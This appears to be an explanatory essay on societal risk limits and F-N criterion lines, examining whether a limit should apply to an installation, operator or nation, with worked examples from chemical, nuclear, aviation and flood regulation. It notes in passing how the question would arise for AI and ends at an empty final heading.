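# Choosing the unit for a societal risk limit: installation, operator or nation

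## What a societal risk limit measures, and why its unit matters

A societal risk limit is a ceiling on how often accidents that kill many people may happen. Regulators have drawn up such limits for chemical plants in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and for dams in the United States and Canada. A typical limit pairs a frequency with a death toll, such as no more than one accident in 10,000 years that kills ten or more people. This wording doesn't specify whether to count the accidents of one plant, of every plant a company owns, or of the whole country. The unit of aggregation is the thing whose accidents a regulator adds together before comparing the total with the limit. The same number can be strict for one unit and very lax for another. Anyone setting a limit of this kind for artificial intelligence would have to choose between one model, one developer and all the AI systems in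 use.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular person dies because of a hazard. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook from TU Delft, defines it as the yearly chance of the accident multiplied by the chance that the person dies if it happens. Suppose a tank bursts once in 10,000 years on average, and a burst would kill one in ten of the people living at a certain spot. Each person living there has an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year.

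A risk figure means little until one knows whose risk it is. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates this with hang-gliding. A national average of one death in twenty million is meaningless in that case because the risk that matters is the risk to people who hang-glide. For industry, HSE puts the highest risk that any member of the public should have to bear from a single large plant at 1 in 10,000 a year, and expects most plants to stay well below that.

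Societal risk is the chance that many people die in one accident, whoever they are. It can be high even where each individual's risk is low. HSE's example is a supermarket on land where a permanent resident would run a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone who shops there once a week runs a far lower risk, but a major accident would be a disaster because the shop is full of people.

TU Delft separates the two measures with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the fault kills one person a century. With 10 million it kills 100 people a year, although no driver is any less safe than before. (These are single deaths in separate crashes, so the example is really about total harm and not about disasters, but the multiplication works the same way for both.)

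Some practitioners confuse individual and societal limits. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) list the errors they meet as safety consultants to chemical companies. One is to assume that if the individual limit is 1 in 100,000, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. But the individual limit stays at 1 in 100,000, because each of the ten has the same claim to protection whether or not the other nine are there. A separate societal limit accounts for the size of the group.

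A societal limit is needed partly because an individual limit does not restrict how many people one accident may kill. The individual limit deals with fairness, by stopping a regulator from placing an outsized risk on the few people who live nearest. HSE also observes that people take a single event with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident raises questions of responsibility and public accountability. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's later account of how it makes decisions, adds that after a disaster the public may lose trust in the company, the regulator and the government together, even if the precautions were very good. That last reason involves some self-interest on the regulator's part, but a regulator would also struggle to protect people without public trust.

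HSE would like to measure the full harm from a nuclear accident, including abandoned land, lost electricity and political disruption, each weighted by its probability. In 1992 there was no agreed way to value these effects, so it used the chance of an accident that kills a given number of people as a proxy.

### Building an F-N curve

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The example below is an invented chemical plant with four possible accidents. Its accident frequencies are per million years of operation, to avoid long strings of zeros.

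| Accident scenario | Deaths | Frequency of this scenario | F: frequency of this many deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud reaches the town | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Explosion beside a busy road | 50 | 4 | 5 |
| Fire spreads to a workshop next door | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Small leak at the fence | 2 | 80 | 100 |

We add the frequencies starting with the accident that has the largest death toll. Only the toxic cloud kills 200 people, so F at 200 is 1 per million years. Both the cloud and the explosion kill 50 or more, so F at 50 is 1 plus 4, or 5 per million years. We continue down to the small leak, where F includes all four accidents and reaches 100 per million years, or one in 10,000 years. The graph of F looks like a staircase with one step for each accident. It is flat between 50 and 200 deaths because no accident at this plant has a toll between those two numbers.

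F is the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. If it covered only accidents that kill exactly N, an analyst could meet any limit by splitting one scenario into several, with 49, 50 and 51 deaths.

A real assessment has many more steps, because the number of deaths from a single leak depends on the wind, how many people are nearby and how many of them are indoors. It is also much less certain than the table suggests. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009), results from different teams of analysts quite commonly differ by a factor of 100, depending on the data they use. Assessments also differ on whether they count the plant's own workers among the dead.

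Another measure, potential loss of life, is found by multiplying each toll by its frequency and adding up the results. For the invented plant, it is 710 deaths per million years. This measure is easy to grasp, but it would be the same for a plant that killed 710 people one at a time over that period, so a regulator worried about disasters needs the curve.

### The criterion line and the three bands

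A criterion line is a limit drawn on the same graph. Its formula is

F = C/N^a

where C sets the height of the line and a its steepness. C is the frequency that the line allows for accidents with one death or more. The exponent a fixes how much rarer an accident has to be as its toll grows: with a = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a = 2 it must be a hundred times rarer. Both axes are normally logarithmic, which makes the line straight.

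The choice of a is a value judgement. TU Delft calls a line with a = 1 risk neutral and one with a = 2 risk averse. It reports the usual argument for the steeper line, which is that the public may mind the loss of 1,000 people in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths. The Dutch line for industrial plants has C = 1/1,000 and a = 2. Stanley and colleagues describe the British line as having a = 1 and passing through HSE's one published point, an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years. This gives C = 1/100.

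Regulators often draw two lines, which divide the graph into three bands:

- Above the upper line the risk is intolerable. HSE's general rule is to refuse such an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can modify it or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- Between the lines the company must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. HSE calls this band "tolerable" and is careful to distinguish that from "acceptable": people live with the risk for the sake of a benefit, and expect someone to keep working on it.
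- Below the lower line the risk is negligible, or in HSE's term "broadly acceptable", and the regulator does not usually ask for more.

In Britain the lower line is one hundredth of the upper one. The figures below compare the invented plant with the British and Dutch lines, again per million years.

| Deaths (N or more) | The plant | British upper line | British lower line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
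| 200 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 5 | 200 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 250 |

The plant is in the middle British band throughout, nearer the bottom than the top. It exceeds the Dutch line 40-fold at 200 deaths and passes only at two. Crossing the Dutch line or the upper British line does not automatically rule a plant out. Dutch authorities may accept a plant above their line if they give reasons, and they must justify a plant below it as well. In Britain, Stanley and colleagues note that HSE's later guidance relabelled the top band "uncomfortably high" for societal risk. They think this is probably because HSE does not force companies in that band to reduce the risk.

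### One limit and 500 plants

Disagreements over C and a are visible on the graph, but a disagreement over the unit is easier to miss because the line looks the same whether it applies to an installation, an operator or a nation.

Suppose a country's regulator allows each chemical plant one accident with ten or more deaths per 10,000 years. This looks strict for a single plant, which would have about a 1 in 250 chance of such an accident over a 40-year working life. But if the country has 500 plants that each just meet the limit, it should expect one such accident every 20 years on average, or two over the same 40 years. If the plants fail independently, the country has only about a one in seven chance of avoiding any such accident in that time, even though every plant complies with the limit.

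The Danish Environmental Protection Agency makes the same calculation in a footnote. If an accident is expected once in 10,000 years at one plant, one such accident is expected every year across 10,000 similar plants.

If the regulator had meant the limit for all 500 plants together, an equal share for each would be one accident in 5 million years, and a plant that comfortably meets the limit when it applies to each plant would fail badly. Assuming that all 500 plants are exactly at the limit gives a worst case, and the true total depends on how far below it they are. But a limit for each plant does not restrict the number of plants.

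### The candidate units

There are seven units that a regulator might plausibly choose:

- scenario: one sequence of events, such as a tank that overflows and catches fire;
- installation: one plant, tank or reactor that can cause an accident;
- site: all installations inside one boundary, whether one company runs them or several;
- length of route: a stretch of pipeline, railway or road that carries dangerous substances, perhaps a kilometre, perhaps the whole line;
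- operator: the company that controls one or more sites (for AI, the developer);
- industry: all installations of one technology, whoever owns them and on whichever side of a border they stand;
- nation: every installation of a kind inside one country.

Engineers use the scenario as a unit mainly for convenience, because they decide about one valve or alarm at a time and want a target for that decision. It is a weak unit for a public limit, since a plant can meet the target for every scenario and still exceed the limit when the risks are added together. The Danish agency found this gap in Danish guidance from 1989, which set requirements for accident sequences without addressing their combined risk. Stanley and colleagues address this by making the target for each scenario ten times stricter than the one for the site, assuming that a site has about ten comparable accidents. They admit that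 this rule of thumb is very generic and will often not fit.

For the people who bear the risk, the natural unit is a place. A family living beside an industrial site has no reason to care which tank the gas came from or which company on the site owned it, so the site is a better unit for them than the installation or the operator. For people living along a railway, the equivalent is a length of route. When British advisers studied the transport of dangerous substances, in one test they compared each major route with a limit derived from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, so that nobody near a route would face a higher societal risk than the Canvey community did. A national border is a poor boundary for this purpose because harm can cross it. HSE conceded that some French reactors could in principle have an accident affecting southern Britain, and that it could not include them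 in its calculations.

Responsibility is a reason to set the limit for an installation, a site or an operator. British law starts from the principle that whoever creates a risk at work must protect others from it, and a limit is easiest to enforce on someone who holds a permit, can pay for extra safety equipment and can shut the plant down. Nobody manages an industry as a whole, so if the national total is too high while every plant complies, there is no company to prosecute and the government must deal with the problem.

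Public reaction to an accident often extends beyond the operator involved. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, in the south of England. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, and formal licensing was normally reserved for things like explosives and nuclear plants. Public consultation nevertheless supported a licensing scheme for commercial providers of adventure activities, which came into force in 1996. The scheme covered other providers and other sports, including caving and climbing. One case cannot prove a rule, but it suggests that people ask whether the whole activity is under control and are unlikely to consider the number of accidents per operator first.

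A regulator that assesses proposals one at a time may not notice the total risk growing. In 15 years, HSE had assessed over 5,000 proposals for buildings near hazardous plants, using a method that did not explicitly consider national societal risk. Each proposal added very little to that risk, but HSE acknowledged that together such developments would eventually add significantly to it if uncontrolled. The Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences in the Netherlands had the same worry, and concluded that societal risk should be limited primarily at the national level, with limits for single installations derived from the national limit.

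For nuclear power, by contrast, HSE decided in 1992 to apply its limit to each plant. It recognised that any reactor in a programme could cause a major accident, so what matters is "the greater risk attaching to the whole family of plants", and in 1988 it had suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. But nobody knew what risks future designs would carry, decisions on new stations would come one at a time, and competing companies might propose them. HSE still thought there was clearly some maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but found it "difficult or impossible" to specify that number from current estimates of risk.

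## How to convert a limit from one unit to another

If HSE had known the risk of each future reactor, it could have converted from one reactor to a whole programme mostly by addition, and from the programme back to one reactor by division. Both calculations assume that accidents at different reactors are independent. When they aren't, the answer can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Adding units together

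Suppose ten identical plants each have one possible accident, which kills ten people and happens 10 times per million years of operation. If the accidents happen separately, the ten plants together have 100 accidents per million years. Each accident still kills ten people, so the F-N curve for the group is the curve for one plant moved straight up by a factor of ten.

Plants with different accidents add in the same way. The frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths across two plants is the frequency at one plus the frequency at the other, and the same goes for any other N. So if n units each lie exactly on the criterion line C/N^a, their total is

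F = nC/N^a

The limit for a group of n installations is n times the limit for one, and the slope of the line stays the same. For 500 plants, each at the Dutch limit, the constant C rises from 1/1,000 to 1/2, which means an accident with ten or more deaths every 200 years on average.

This total is a ceiling, and plants may stay well below it as a group even if each one touches its own line. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with two systems, each held to the line F = 1/N. One system kills ten people once in 10 years and the other kills 100 people once a century, so each touches the line. The summed line is 2/N, which allows an accident with ten or more deaths every 5 years, but the two systems together produce one about every 9 years. For accidents with 100 or more deaths, the summed line allows one every 50 years and the systems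 produce one a century. Their combined frequency never exceeds 55% of the summed line, because the two systems touch their lines at different death tolls.

Evans and Høj see this as a defect in F-N lines, since two systems that are each just tolerable ought to be just tolerable together. Evans and Verlander had already made this argument in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). The defect arises because a line tests only the worst point on a curve. For the same reason, as Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines*, two systems that just meet the same line can differ 7.5-fold in expected deaths if one touches the line at a single death toll and the other at every death toll.

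Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises average harm, where each accident is scored by severity. Average harm adds up exactly across plants, but someone must decide how much worse one accident with 100 deaths is than ten accidents with ten deaths each. A regulator who keeps the line can avoid most of the trouble by adding up the plants' actual curves and using nC/N^a only as a worst case.

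### Dividing a limit among units

To go from the whole to its parts, a regulator reverses the sum. With equal shares each of n units gets C/n, and if every unit stays below its share, the total stays below the limit. A national limit with C = 1/10 and 100 plants gives each plant C = 1/1,000. (The Dutch formula for national limits also makes each plant's C inversely proportional to the number of plants.)

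Aviation regulators have used equal division inside a single aircraft. *AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance on aircraft systems, starts from a limit of one serious accident caused by systems per 10 million flight hours. Checking a design against that limit requires analysing all its systems together. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely, and gives each a hundredth of the limit, or one in a billion flight hours. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all at their limits, its total would be three times the overall limit even though each condition passed its own check.

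Baybutt (2012), in *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, finds the same weakness when chemical companies divide a plant's limit among accident scenarios. The companies don't know the number of scenarios until they have identified them all, and by then they can add up the risks and compare the sum with the plant's limit.

Shares don't have to be equal, because any set that adds up to 100% preserves the total. Arithmetic alone can't determine which set is best. Suppose a regulator allows three plants a combined 90 accidents per million years that each kill ten or more people. The plants are a large fuel depot in the countryside, a medium-sized chlorine works in a town, and a small factory that makes ingredients for medicines.

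| Basis for the shares | Fuel depot | Chlorine works | Medicine factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Throughput (60%, 30%, 10%) | 54 | 27 | 9 |
| People exposed (10%, 80%, 10%) | 9 | 72 | 9 |
| Value of products (30%, 20%, 50%) | 27 | 18 | 45 |

The allowance for the chlorine works varies fourfold, and all four rows add up to 90.

Equal shares need no data and leave little to argue about. They are reasonable for similar plants but can be a poor fit for dissimilar ones. Jongejan (2008) recounts in *How safe is safe enough?* that the Dutch government developed its line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), then applied it to refineries and tried to apply it to airports. Bringing Schiphol airport below the line was too expensive, so the government let the airport exceed it.

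Throughput is easy to measure, but a tonne of one substance can be far more dangerous than a tonne of another. Jongejan corrects for this by dividing each quantity by the threshold for that substance in the European Union's Seveso II Directive on major accidents. He tries the method on six fictitious roads. The busiest carries 250,000 tonnes of LPG and 5,000 tonnes of chlorine a year. The thresholds are 200 tonnes for LPG and 25 tonnes for chlorine, so the road scores 1,250 plus 200, or 1,450. That is 36% of the total score for the six roads, so the road gets 36% of the national limit of 1.5/N^2 a year, or 0.54/N^2. The quietest road gets 4%, or 0.06/N^2. Jongejan admits that the method is hardly scientific and offers it mainly to start a debate. One objection is that it ignores where the substances go, so a road through a city centre gets the same allowance as a road through fields with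 the same traffic.

A regulator can use population to give plants in crowded places either larger or smaller shares of the limit. A leak in a town kills more people than the same leak in the countryside, so with equal shares the plant in the town has to be much safer to comply. Giving it a larger share, as in the table, evens out the risk per person exposed. But this also gives the largest allowance to the plant that can do the most damage, and a company could increase its allowance by building closer to houses. Giving crowded places the smallest shares makes sense for plants not yet built, but an old plant that a town has grown around may be unable to meet its share at any reasonable cost.

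Baybutt suggests dividing a company's limit among its facilities according to the sale value of what each produces, arguing that a facility's allowance should reflect its importance to the people it serves. He concedes that these may not be the people it endangers. Price is also a doubtful measure of importance, since drinking water is cheap but essential.

The best basis in principle is the cost of reducing the risk. Suppose that preventing one accident per million years costs £10,000 at the fuel depot and £200,000 at the chlorine works. If the regulator moves one accident per million years from the depot's allowance to the works', the total stays the same and the two companies together save £190,000. The regulator should keep moving the allowance until preventing the next accident costs the same at both. Jongejan favours this basis because he thinks societal limits are about getting the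 most safety for the money, and he objects to uniform limits because they mix this aim with fairness. He leaves fairness to the individual limit, which would still protect the people beside the chlorine works. But he thinks working out the cost for every plant would be too complicated, and that owners would be reluctant to give a regulator sensitive information. Owners would also have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Throughput is therefore a reasonable fallback for plants that differ greatly in size.

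With any of these bases, if the total is fixed, a new plant reduces the shares of the existing ones. The regulator must either keep part of the total in reserve or tighten the permits of companies that have done nothing wrong.

### Splitting a site to pass

If a site is divided but its limit is not, the owner can meet the limit without reducing the risk. Suppose the limit for any site is 100 accidents per million years that kill ten or more people, and one site has 150, so it fails. The owner then registers half of the tanks as a separate site. Each half has 75 such accidents per million years, so both pass, but the neighbours still face 150. Baybutt gives a similar example of a company that splits in two a facility that is at twice its limit.

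An owner can bring a site that exceeds its limit into compliance by splitting it into enough pieces, each held to the same limit. A site at 3.5 times its limit needs at least four. The split has to divide the accident frequency at every death toll where the site exceeds the limit, so it won't work if one large tank exceeds the limit by itself.

The reverse happens when two sites, each at 0.75 times the limit, merge into one site that exceeds it. Jongejan cites Evans and Verlander's example of two airlines, in which moving activities from one to the other could change whether they were judged safe, even though the total activity stayed the same.

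To remove the incentive, a regulator can set a lower limit for a smaller site. If each half gets half of the limit, or 50 accidents per million years, then 75 is again 1.5 times the limit. Evans and Høj start from the condition that the limit for a combined system must equal the sum of the limits for its parts. A limit that is the same for sites of every size violates this condition.

Dutch law used to make it hard to split a plant into two companies, because each counted as the other's neighbour under the individual risk limit. According to Jongejan, the individual risk at the neighbour's premises would almost certainly have forced one of the two to close. The government abandoned this provision in 2004, when it introduced its External Safety Decree.

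### When several units fail together

Now suppose the ten identical plants always fail together, perhaps because an earthquake hits them all. The accident happens 10 times per million years, as it would at one plant, but kills 100 people instead of ten. The table compares this with the separate accidents, using the Dutch line and the British line (C = 1/100, a = 1), each multiplied by ten for the ten plants.

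| | Plants fail separately | Plants always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million years | 100 | 10 |
| Deaths in each accident | 10 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per million years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Summed Dutch line at that toll | 100 | 1 |
| Summed British line at that toll | 10,000 | 1,000 |

In both cases, expected deaths are the same and the group uses 1% of its British allowance. On the Dutch line, however, it goes from exactly at the limit to ten times the limit.

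The general result follows from the formula for the line. A unit on the line has an accident with N deaths at a frequency of C/N^a. When all n units fail together, the frequency is still C/N^a and the toll is nN. At that toll the summed line allows

nC/(nN)^a = n^(1−a) × C/N^a

The actual frequency divided by the allowed frequency is n^(a−1). With a = 1, the ratio is 1 for any number of units, so the group is exactly at its limit whether the units fail separately or together. With a = 2, the ratio is n, so a group of ten units exceeds its limit tenfold. The group exceeds the steeper limit because a common-cause event turns many small accidents into one large one.

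Units rarely fail together every time. Let s be the share of each unit's accident frequency that comes from common-cause events, and suppose that these always hit all n units. Accidents with nN deaths then have a frequency of s × C/N^a, and the group breaks the summed limit at nN deaths if

s > 1/n^(a−1)

With a = 2, the threshold for the common-cause share is 1/n, which is 10% for ten plants, 1% for 100 and 0.2% for 500. With a = 1, the threshold is 100%, so the share can't exceed it.

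These thresholds are generous because they assume that each plant has only one size of accident. If each plant's curve instead follows the limit line at every death toll, the common-cause events have no slack to use up. Separate accidents then take up 1 − s of the summed limit, and common-cause accidents take up s × n^(a−1). For ten plants with a = 2 and a common-cause share s of 10%, the total is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 times the limit. Whenever a is greater than 1, any common-cause share puts the total over the limit.

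The actual share is hard to establish, but there are figures for nuclear reactors. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (Fleming, 2011) reports a 1983 risk assessment for Seabrook, an American power station planned with two reactors. The reactors were nearly independent, each with its own emergency generators and cooling pumps, but they shared the grid connection and the cooling-water tunnels. The analysts estimated 230 cases of core damage per million years for one reactor. For the whole station, they estimated 400 cases per million years with damage to only one reactor and 32 with damage to both. About 14% of each reactor's core damage therefore came from accidents that hit both. If the reactors had failed independently, damage to both in the same year would have been about 600 times rarer.

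Fleming writes that the high frequency of double accidents was surprising because the two units shared so little. For two units and a = 2, the threshold is 50%, so Seabrook's 14% would not break a summed limit in the simple case with one size of accident. But he also discusses stations with up to eight small reactors, for which the threshold is 12.5%. An event that damages two reactors may not damage eight, so the Seabrook share may not apply to a larger station. The absolute numbers are also out of date because later studies of the first reactor found much lower frequencies and the owners cancelled the second.

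A newer study by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives some reason to worry less about accidents at two reactors at once. In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined a site with two nearly identical reactors. Earthquakes accounted for more than half of the frequency of damage to both cores. In the cases they worked out in full, double accidents posed substantially less risk than accidents at one reactor. They warn that the comparison left out some events that could start a double accident.

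Earthquakes are one of many common causes. *An Event Classification Schema for Considering Site Risk*, a University of Maryland thesis, lists six kinds of link between reactors on one site: events that start accidents at several units, shared connections, identical components, physical closeness, the same people, and the same organisation. Several of these can also link units that are far apart, such as plants with the same faulty valve or copies of the same AI model.

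Floods have the same problem on a national scale. The Dutch F-N curve for floods that Jongejan reproduces is based on the assumption that when the defences around one area fail, those around the other areas hold. He calls this optimistic, because one storm could flood several areas. Allowing for that would make small floods rarer on the curve and very large ones more frequent. Jonkman (2007), in *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment*, found that even within a single accident, links between the fates of the people exposed widen the spread in the number of deaths without changing the expected number. The wider spread can determine whether a hazard meets a line with a = 2.

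The safest way to add up the risks of linked units is to treat each joint failure as a separate accident. Fleming builds the curve for a two-reactor station by combining three curves, which cover accidents at the first reactor alone, the second alone, and both together. The method becomes laborious for larger groups, since eight different units have 255 possible combinations. An analyst can often leave out most of these combinations and concentrate on the few events that could affect every unit.

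### Limits per year, per hour and per unit built

A limit also has a time base, and changing it can make the same risk look very different. The conversion is

accidents per year = accidents per operating hour × hours per unit per year × number of units

Take the aviation limit of one accident caused by systems per 10 million flight hours, and an invented fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 20 years. The limit then allows:

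- one accident per 10 million flight hours;
- one accident per 3,300 years for each aircraft;
- one accident for every 170 aircraft built, over their whole lives;
- one accident every 3.3 years for the fleet.

These are all the same limit. If airlines double the fleet or the hours flown, the fleet will have an accident every 20 months even though no aircraft exceeds its limit, just as TU Delft's car killed more people as more drivers bought it.

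The European guidance also describes its limits in words. It calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, according to the text reproduced by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company. The unit is therefore the whole type. The invented fleet flies 60 million hours in total, so a failure condition with a limit of one per billion hours has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, which fits the description. But if the aircraft has 100 such conditions, all at their limits, we should expect six accidents over the life of the type.

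An hourly rate can mislead even for one aircraft, because some dangers depend on the number of flights, not their length. MathPages, a website on mathematics, compares two systems that each have one catastrophic failure per billion hours on an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights. The danger from the first system grows with the length of the flight, while the danger from the second is the same on every flight, as it might be for a part that matters only on landing. On an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, the first system still has one failure per billion hours, but the second has five, because the aircraft makes five times as many flights in the same number of hours.

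The year is the natural base for people living next to a plant, because they are there whether or not it runs. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours for aircraft because exposure time relates best to people's lives. That is a good argument for passengers, who are at risk only while they fly. But an hourly limit does not restrict the total number of hours, just as a limit for each plant does not restrict the number of plants, so a regulator cannot use either alone to limit how often disasters happen. A limit per unit built can help a designer, but the regulator needs to know how many units there will be and how long they will last to work out a yearly total.

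The unit can also be easy to miss in the denominator of a rate. Seabrook's estimate was 230 cases of core damage per million reactor-years and 430 per million station-years, so a reader who misses the word before "years" could easily compare the wrong figure with a limit.

### A checklist for reading a published limit

- Find out whose accidents the limit adds together. If the text says "plant" or "facility", look for a definition, and check whether an owner could get a second allowance by registering a second company.
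- Multiply C by the number of units that exist now, and by the number likely in 20 years. If the resulting total would be unacceptable, the limit needs a cap on the number of units or a share that shrinks as the number grows.
- If the limit is itself a share of a larger one, find the larger one and add up all the shares. They sometimes rest on a guess at the number of parts, as with the 100 failure conditions in an aircraft.
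- Look at a. If it is above 1, ask what share of the accident frequency comes from events that hit several units, and compare it with 1/n^(a−1).
- Check that the risk assessment looked for such events at all. Fleming noted in 2011 that American standards for reactor risk assessments did not require it.
- Convert the limit to accidents per year for everything in use, and compare limits from different industries only after doing so.

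## What counts as one installation or one site

HSE defines the unit of the British limit in a footnote. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE proposed in 2001 that an accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. The limit applies to "a single major industrial activity", which the footnote defines as an activity whose risk someone assesses as a whole. HSE gives three examples:

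- all the chemical plants and stores that one company controls in one location or within a site boundary;
- a cross-country pipeline;
- a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

The general definition is circular because it defines the unit as whatever people assess together, without saying how much that should be. Readers have to use the examples to decide what to include.

The footnote's first example can be read in two ways when, for instance, four companies run chemical plants behind one fence in an industrial park. If an activity is whatever one company controls, the park contains four activities, which together are allowed one accident with 50 deaths every 1,250 years. If an activity is everything within a site boundary, the four companies must share a single allowance of one such accident every 5,000 years.

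The other two examples don't define the unit by company. HSE counts a railway line as one activity even if several companies run trains on it. Length doesn't matter either, so a 300-kilometre pipeline gets the same allowance as one tank farm. The three examples probably have little in common except that an analyst would normally cover each in one study.

HSE calls its criteria, including this limit, guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. It had in mind cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as a large chemical site next to a housing estate, and it warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. A loose definition does less harm in a guideline than in a statute, but a company close to the limit would still want to know which reading applies.

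### Canvey Island and the missing factor of ten

HSE took the limit from Canvey Island, where several hazardous installations stood near the same population. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the investigation there began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for an additional refinery. The analysts studied the whole Canvey and Thurrock area. Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after the companies made improvements.

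The Canvey judgement was about how much risk people in the area should bear from all the installations together. In 2001 HSE used it to set a limit for a single activity, which was one accident with 50 or more deaths every 5,000 years on average. If five companies near one town each just meet that limit, the town can expect such an accident every 1,000 years on average, and no minister ever called that tolerable. At Canvey, each company could have imposed as much risk as the original judgement allowed for all of them together.

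Two accounts from 1992 keep closer to the original unit. Both describe the transport study by a government advisory committee, which used Canvey as its benchmark. HSE summarises the committee's limit as one for "a local community". Williamson (1992), in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives*, who was then Britain's chief inspector of explosives, writes that risks above the line are intolerable "if concentrated in any one locality". The committee therefore defined its unit by the people who might die, and HSE's later footnote defines it by the source of the danger. (The committee also scaled the Canvey figure up to national trade, to get a benchmark for the whole country.)

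The 1992 accounts also have a different number. Both put the limit at one accident in 5,000 years with 500 deaths, where the 2001 document has 50. The difference isn't a matter of reading two points off the same line. Both lines have a = 1, so they are parallel and a factor of ten apart:

| Deaths (N or more) | 1992 line (C = 1/10) | 2001 line (C = 1/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | once in 500 years | once in 5,000 years |
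| 100 | once in 1,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 500 | once in 5,000 years | once in 50,000 years |

A tenfold difference between two limits is enough to change whether an installation meets them. In 1992 HSE was proposing that the refuge on an offshore platform, where the crew shelter from a fire or explosion, should fail less than once in 1,000 years. If a failure killed all 100 people on a platform, a frequency of once in 1,000 years would be exactly on the 1992 line and ten times above the 2001 line. HSE cautioned against reading much into where the point fell.

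HSE does not explain the change where it sets out the 2001 limit. It attributes the limit to Canvey, as the earlier accounts do, and adds that the advisory committee endorsed it, although the committee's own figure was 500. HSE may have tightened the limit on purpose, or someone may have made a mistake.

A third possibility is that HSE divided the area's limit among about ten sites, which would make the change of unit reasonable. Ten sites that each meet the 2001 line add up to C = 1/10, the 1992 line for a whole community, so this division would give the 50-death figure. But HSE mentions no such division, and it gives the same allowance to an entire pipeline, so it is safer to treat the match as a coincidence. Anyone who borrows "the Canvey limit" should state both the death toll and the unit.

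### Installations inside a Dutch establishment

Dutch analysts use two units. The establishment is the whole location for which an operator must write a safety report, and the installations are the separate pieces of plant inside it. Uijt de Haag and Ale (2005) explain how to tell one installation from the next in *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment*, better known as the Purple Book.

Uijt de Haag and Ale count two pieces of plant as separate installations if they can be isolated from each other very soon after an accident, so that a leak from one does not release a significant amount from the other. Two vessels joined by an open pipe are therefore one installation, but a fast-closing valve in the pipe can make them two. A process installation may include several tanks and the pipes between them. A storage tank always counts as separate, even if it has its own heat exchanger or circulation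 system. Uijt de Haag and Ale admit that the division is complex and open to discussion, and advise the operator and the authority to consult each other.

The purpose of the division is to save work. An establishment can have a very large number of installations, most of which add little to the risk, so the analyst gives each one a score and studies only the worst. The score for intrinsic hazard is

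A = Q × O1 × O2 × O3 / G

where Q is the quantity of the dangerous substance in kilograms and G is a threshold for that substance, which is 10,000 kg for anything flammable. The three factors adjust for the conditions. O1 is 1 for a process installation and 0.1 for storage. O2 is 1 for most outdoor plant and 0.1 for plant inside a strong enclosure. O3 runs from 0.1 to 10, depending on how much of the substance would turn to gas.

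The analyst then allows for distance. For a flammable substance, the selection number at a point L metres away is A × (100/L)³. For a toxic substance the exponent is 2, because toxic clouds stay dangerous further out. An installation goes into the full assessment if its number is above 1 at the nearest housing, or if its number at some point on the site boundary is above 1 and more than half of the highest number for any installation at that point.

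Suppose an outdoor process installation holds 20 tonnes of propane under pressure, 200 metres from the boundary, with houses much further away. Its factors are 1, 1 and 10, so A is 20. The selection number at the boundary is 20 × (1/2)³, or 2.5, and if no other installation scores much higher there, the analyst must study it. If the operator then fits fast-closing valves that divide it into four installations with 5 tonnes each, each has a selection number of about 0.6, and all four drop out of the assessment.

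The lower score is partly deserved, because the largest possible release is now a quarter of what it was. But the four smaller accidents can still happen, and their combined frequency would be missing from the F-N curve. The half-of-the-highest rule can have a similar effect. If one large tank scores 4 at a point on the boundary and ten smaller tanks score 1.9 each, only the large tank qualifies there, although the others add up to 19. (The scores ignore how often each tank fails, so the sum is only a rough guide.)

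Uijt de Haag and Ale acknowledge that their method can wrongly leave out some installations, such as loading bays and the pipelines between units. They give the authority the final decision, so it can put back what the method omits. An authority that suspects an operator of dividing a plant too finely should use this power.

The analyst's final result is the risk from the whole establishment, so a Dutch "installation" is only a unit of analysis. An operator who compared each installation separately with the societal limit would be making the same mistake that some chemical companies make with scenarios.

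### Neighbours and knock-on accidents

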